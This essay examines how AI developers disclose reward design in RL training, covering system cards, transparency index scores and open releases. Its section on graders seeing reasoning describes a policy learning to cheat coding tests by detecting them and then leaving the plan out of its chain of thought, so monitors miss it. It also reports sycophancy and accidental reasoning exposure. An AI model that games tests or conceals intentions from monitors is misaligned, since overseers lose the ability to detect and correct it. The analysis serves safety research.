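The critic's verdicts are the same in all three rows, but training makes the second-best response more probable under the first two conversions and less probable under the third.

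The conversion also sets the scale of the critic's rewards, which determines how much writing counts relative to programming. A reader who has only the loss function and the published rubrics therefore can't tell how strongly either half of the reward shaped the model.

### Model cards and system cards

Developers also publish shorter documents for users and the general public, which tend to contain less about rewards than the technical reports do. DeepSeek's (2026) model card for V3.2 calls post-training "optimization training" and describes it as work with question-answer pairs that the company's research team constructs or annotates, by hand or automatically. A small portion of the pairs may draw on user input, which DeepSeek says it encrypts and anonymises. The card doesn't mention reinforcement learning, rewards or judges, although the model went through thousands of steps of RL.

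OpenAI doesn't publish a recipe for its flagship models, so its system cards are the nearest equivalent. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section on data and training starts on page 6 and is less than two pages long. Monitorability, or how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning, runs from page 43 to page 70. The card also has short sections on training for alignment values and on "metagaming" in training. Even together, the training sections have little room for the kind of detail in the table.

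That is partly because OpenAI writes system cards to report on safety, not to let a reader rebuild the model. The basic layout has also been fairly stable. The 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini has a section headed "Model Data and Training", where OpenAI begins by explaining that its reasoning models learn to reason through RL. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses the same heading.

### What the Transparency Index measures

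The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to score developers on disclosure. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), rated 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from the sources of training data to the handling of security incidents.

| Group | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
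| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The overall average was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. Among the companies in both editions, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. These falls don't cleanly measure growing secrecy, because Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators and added new companies between editions. But some of the decline is real. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

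Developers that publish a model's weights don't necessarily publish how they made it. Two developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81 on the Index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. The gap may exaggerate the difference in openness, because the Index team had to gather the information on DeepSeek and Alibaba itself, and companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher.

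For hybrid rewards, the Index is a blunt instrument. None of the 100 indicators is named for rewards, graders or rubrics. The nearest ones ask about stages of training, the objective of each stage, instructions to the people who create data, training code, and whether an outsider could obtain the data. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, from the research centre that hosts the Index, gives the scores for Qwen3:

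| Indicator | Qwen3's score | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Model stages | 1 | Alibaba describes the stages of pre-training and post-training |
| Model objectives | 1 | Alibaba names each stage by its objective |
| Purpose of synthetic data | 1 | Alibaba gives a purpose for each method of generating data |
| Instructions for data generation | 0 | No instructions to annotators |
| Data replicability | 0 | No information |
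| Code access | 0 | No training code |

Qwen3 scored 6 out of 34 on the indicators that cover how a developer builds a model, a low total that fits the gaps in the first table. But two of the six points are for stages and objectives, where rewards should be covered. The scorers credited Alibaba with two post-training stages, which are actually the Qwen team's two overall aims for post-training. Elsewhere in the same document, the scorers name all four stages, including general RL.

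The objectives indicator is also easy to satisfy. The scorers' example of an adequate answer covers RLHF in one sentence, saying roughly that it aligns the model's outputs with human preferences. Alibaba's score on this indicator would be the same whether it published every weight in its general reward or none. A company can also earn points for disclosures that have little to do with the reward. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI did so by naming its web crawler and explaining how site owners can block it.

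An indicator for hybrid rewards could cover the share of prompts each grader scored and how widely its scores varied within a group. These numbers would fit in a small table and let a reader estimate how much each signal contributed to the policy.

### What a fully open recipe allows

OLMo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, contrasts most clearly with the four reports in the first table. The institute published the final weights, intermediate checkpoints, training code and training data, including the prompts for RL. NVIDIA's release of Nemotron 3 in December 2025 was less complete. It included weights, a large part of the training data and a library of RL environments, which contain both tasks and the code that scores them.

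The main benefit of releasing the checkpoint from before RL, the prompts and the graders is that an outsider can change one thing and rerun a stage. They could remove the chat prompts and see whether the model gets better at mathematics, or double the weight on one score and track the others. Many developers' own reports leave out these comparisons. For instance, we can't tell whether R1's late preference phase made it worse at programming, because nobody outside DeepSeek has the checkpoint from step 1,300.

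Even a complete release wouldn't make the result exactly repeatable, since RL samples responses at random and small numerical differences accumulate over a run. The compute required is a bigger obstacle. The mixed run in *To Mix or To Merge* took about 10,000 GPU hours for a model with only 4 billion parameters, so most outside tests will use smaller models or shorter runs, and some effects may not carry over to larger models.

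Partial releases can also be misleading. The Index awards its point for code access even if the published code differs from what the company uses internally. Its standard for replicable data is stricter and requires a list of all data that is public or available from third parties, with directions for obtaining it. Reproducing a hybrid pipeline also requires access to the judge. If the developer used a judge model through another company's API and that company later withdraws it, nobody can reproduce the rewards exactly, even if everything else is open.

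### Whether graders see the reasoning

Most reports are vague about which part of a model's output the grader receives. The Qwen team, for example, writes that its judge scores the model's "response", which may or may not include the *chain of thought*, the reasoning the model writes before its answer. This matters because developers increasingly read the chain of thought to catch misbehaviour. If the grader receives it too, the policy may learn to keep signs of misbehaviour out of it.

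Suppose the policy writes four programs for a coding task. All four cheat by detecting the tests and returning the expected outputs, and in two cases the chain of thought describes the plan. A grader that sees only the programs gives all four a reward of 1, so the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing. A grader that also sees the reasoning gives 0 to the two programs whose plan was described. Those two now get an advantage of −1, and the other two get +1. The policy learns to cheat without mentioning it, which removes the evidence from the reasoning that a monitor would read.

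Letting the grader look can also help. If one of the four programs had been an honest solution, it would also have received +1, so the grader would have pushed the policy towards both honest work and silent cheating. Which effect is stronger depends on how often the policy solves the task honestly, and on tasks it can't solve, the grader can reward only silent cheating.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI now recommends that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the reasoning remains useful for monitoring. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. It wants this documentation to approach a *safety case*, the kind of evidence-based argument about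 risk that other safety-critical industries use. The guidelines cover only RL training, not deployment.

OpenAI also recommends tuning graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. This is compatible with the earlier advice, but following both makes exploits harder to detect, because the grader must identify them from the policy's actions and final output alone. OpenAI's other suggestions, such as using agents and manual review to clean the training tasks, would reduce the number of exploits that reach the grader.

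R1's pipeline doesn't follow this rule, because its safety model and its language reward both scored the reasoning. The language reward is probably harmless for monitoring, because a word count doesn't depend on what the reasoning reveals, and keeping to one language makes the reasoning easier to read. The safety reward is more worrying because it could teach the policy to leave dangerous intentions out of its reasoning and still act on them. DeepSeek still had a reasonable motive, since people who use an open-weight model can read its reasoning, including any harmful text in it.

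Hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't remove all the training pressure on it, because GRPO still reinforces the reasoning along with the answer. Length penalties also shape the reasoning, regardless of its content, and a policy under a tight length budget may drop sentences that would have helped a monitor.

A rule against showing the reward function the chain of thought can also be broken by accident. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic had already found a separate error in Opus 4.6's training that exposed far fewer episodes, most of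 them near the end. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after finding that separate error.

The 8% figure doesn't measure how much the models learned from the exposure. Most of the exposed reasoning may have had no effect on the reward, or the affected tasks may have given the models little to hide. It would help to know which graders received the text and whether it changed their scores. But outsiders can discuss the problem only because Anthropic disclosed it. Developers who don't report which text their graders receive may have made the same mistake.

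### Arguments for secrecy and for disclosure

Competition is the most obvious reason to keep a reward private. A developer may spend months on prompts, rubrics and failed runs, and a rival could save much of that effort by reading about the result. This argument is good for rubrics, since a bank of 10,000 would be useful to almost anyone, but it is weak for weights. A weight of 0.3 on one judge's score is of little use to a rival whose judge has a different scale and whose policy makes different mistakes. Weights are among the items that developers disclose least, though disclosing them would probably help rivals less than disclosing most other parts of the pipeline.

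The Index results also suggest that competition doesn't force every company into secrecy. IBM scored 95, and Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure mostly reflects how much priority a company gives it. IBM is an imperfect counterexample, though, because it sells mainly to businesses, which may value documentation more than an appealing chat personality. Five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low score but have little incentive to earn a high one.

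Another worry is that publishing a reward makes it easier to game. The policy in training finds weaknesses by trial and error whether or not the reward is published, as it did with the empty phrases that Zhao and colleagues noticed. Publication could still help people get harmful answers out of a finished model, because a safety rubric shows what the developer did and didn't think of. Published rubrics could also end up in the pre-training data of later models, which might then tailor their answers to the judge from the start of RL. This is speculative, but the effect would be hard to reverse.

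Publishing a rubric also lets outsiders find its faults. The Kimi team printed its core and prescriptive rubrics, so readers can see that none of the five rubrics measures whether a response is true, and that they don't contain the ban on hedging that the team attributes to them. A developer worried about gaming could publish the general criteria and withhold the individual prompts, the reference answers and any trigger phrases it has found.

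Disclosure is most valuable when something has gone wrong. OpenAI attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy partly to a new reward based on users' ratings, but it didn't publish how much weight each reward signal had, so nobody else can check whether the new reward was large enough to have caused the change. Outsiders would also need to know how the scores were normalised and what each signal gave to a sample of candid and flattering replies. A few hundred scored replies, with private text removed, would allow a fairly good test without exposing the rest of the pipeline.

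Faults can also pass from one model to another, since old models often help to grade new ones, as DeepSeek-V3 did for R1 and Qwen2.5-72B did for Qwen3. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI recommends in its September guidelines that training pipelines make it easy to identify every downstream use of a misaligned model, so that developers can undo the effects if necessary. The Chinese news site gives data generation and grading as examples. OpenAI means this as an internal record, but a public list of which models graded which would take a few lines and would let other developers check whether a judge they rely on has a known fault.

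A developer can also take a middle course and open its training to a few outsiders, who then publish their conclusions. OpenAI signed agreements of this kind in November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, the assessors can get access to model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to staff, depending on what they need.

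Apollo's part is the most relevant to rewards. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI examining four claims, one of which is that training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. Apollo plans to publish a separate report on training incentives, including its methods and limitations.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can't publish what it learned only from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

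An arrangement like this could let assessors answer questions that a system card leaves open, such as whether a grader rewarded concealment, without revealing the training method to competitors. Readers still couldn't replicate the work, and they would have to trust the assessors' judgement about evidence that OpenAI may have asked the assessors to remove.
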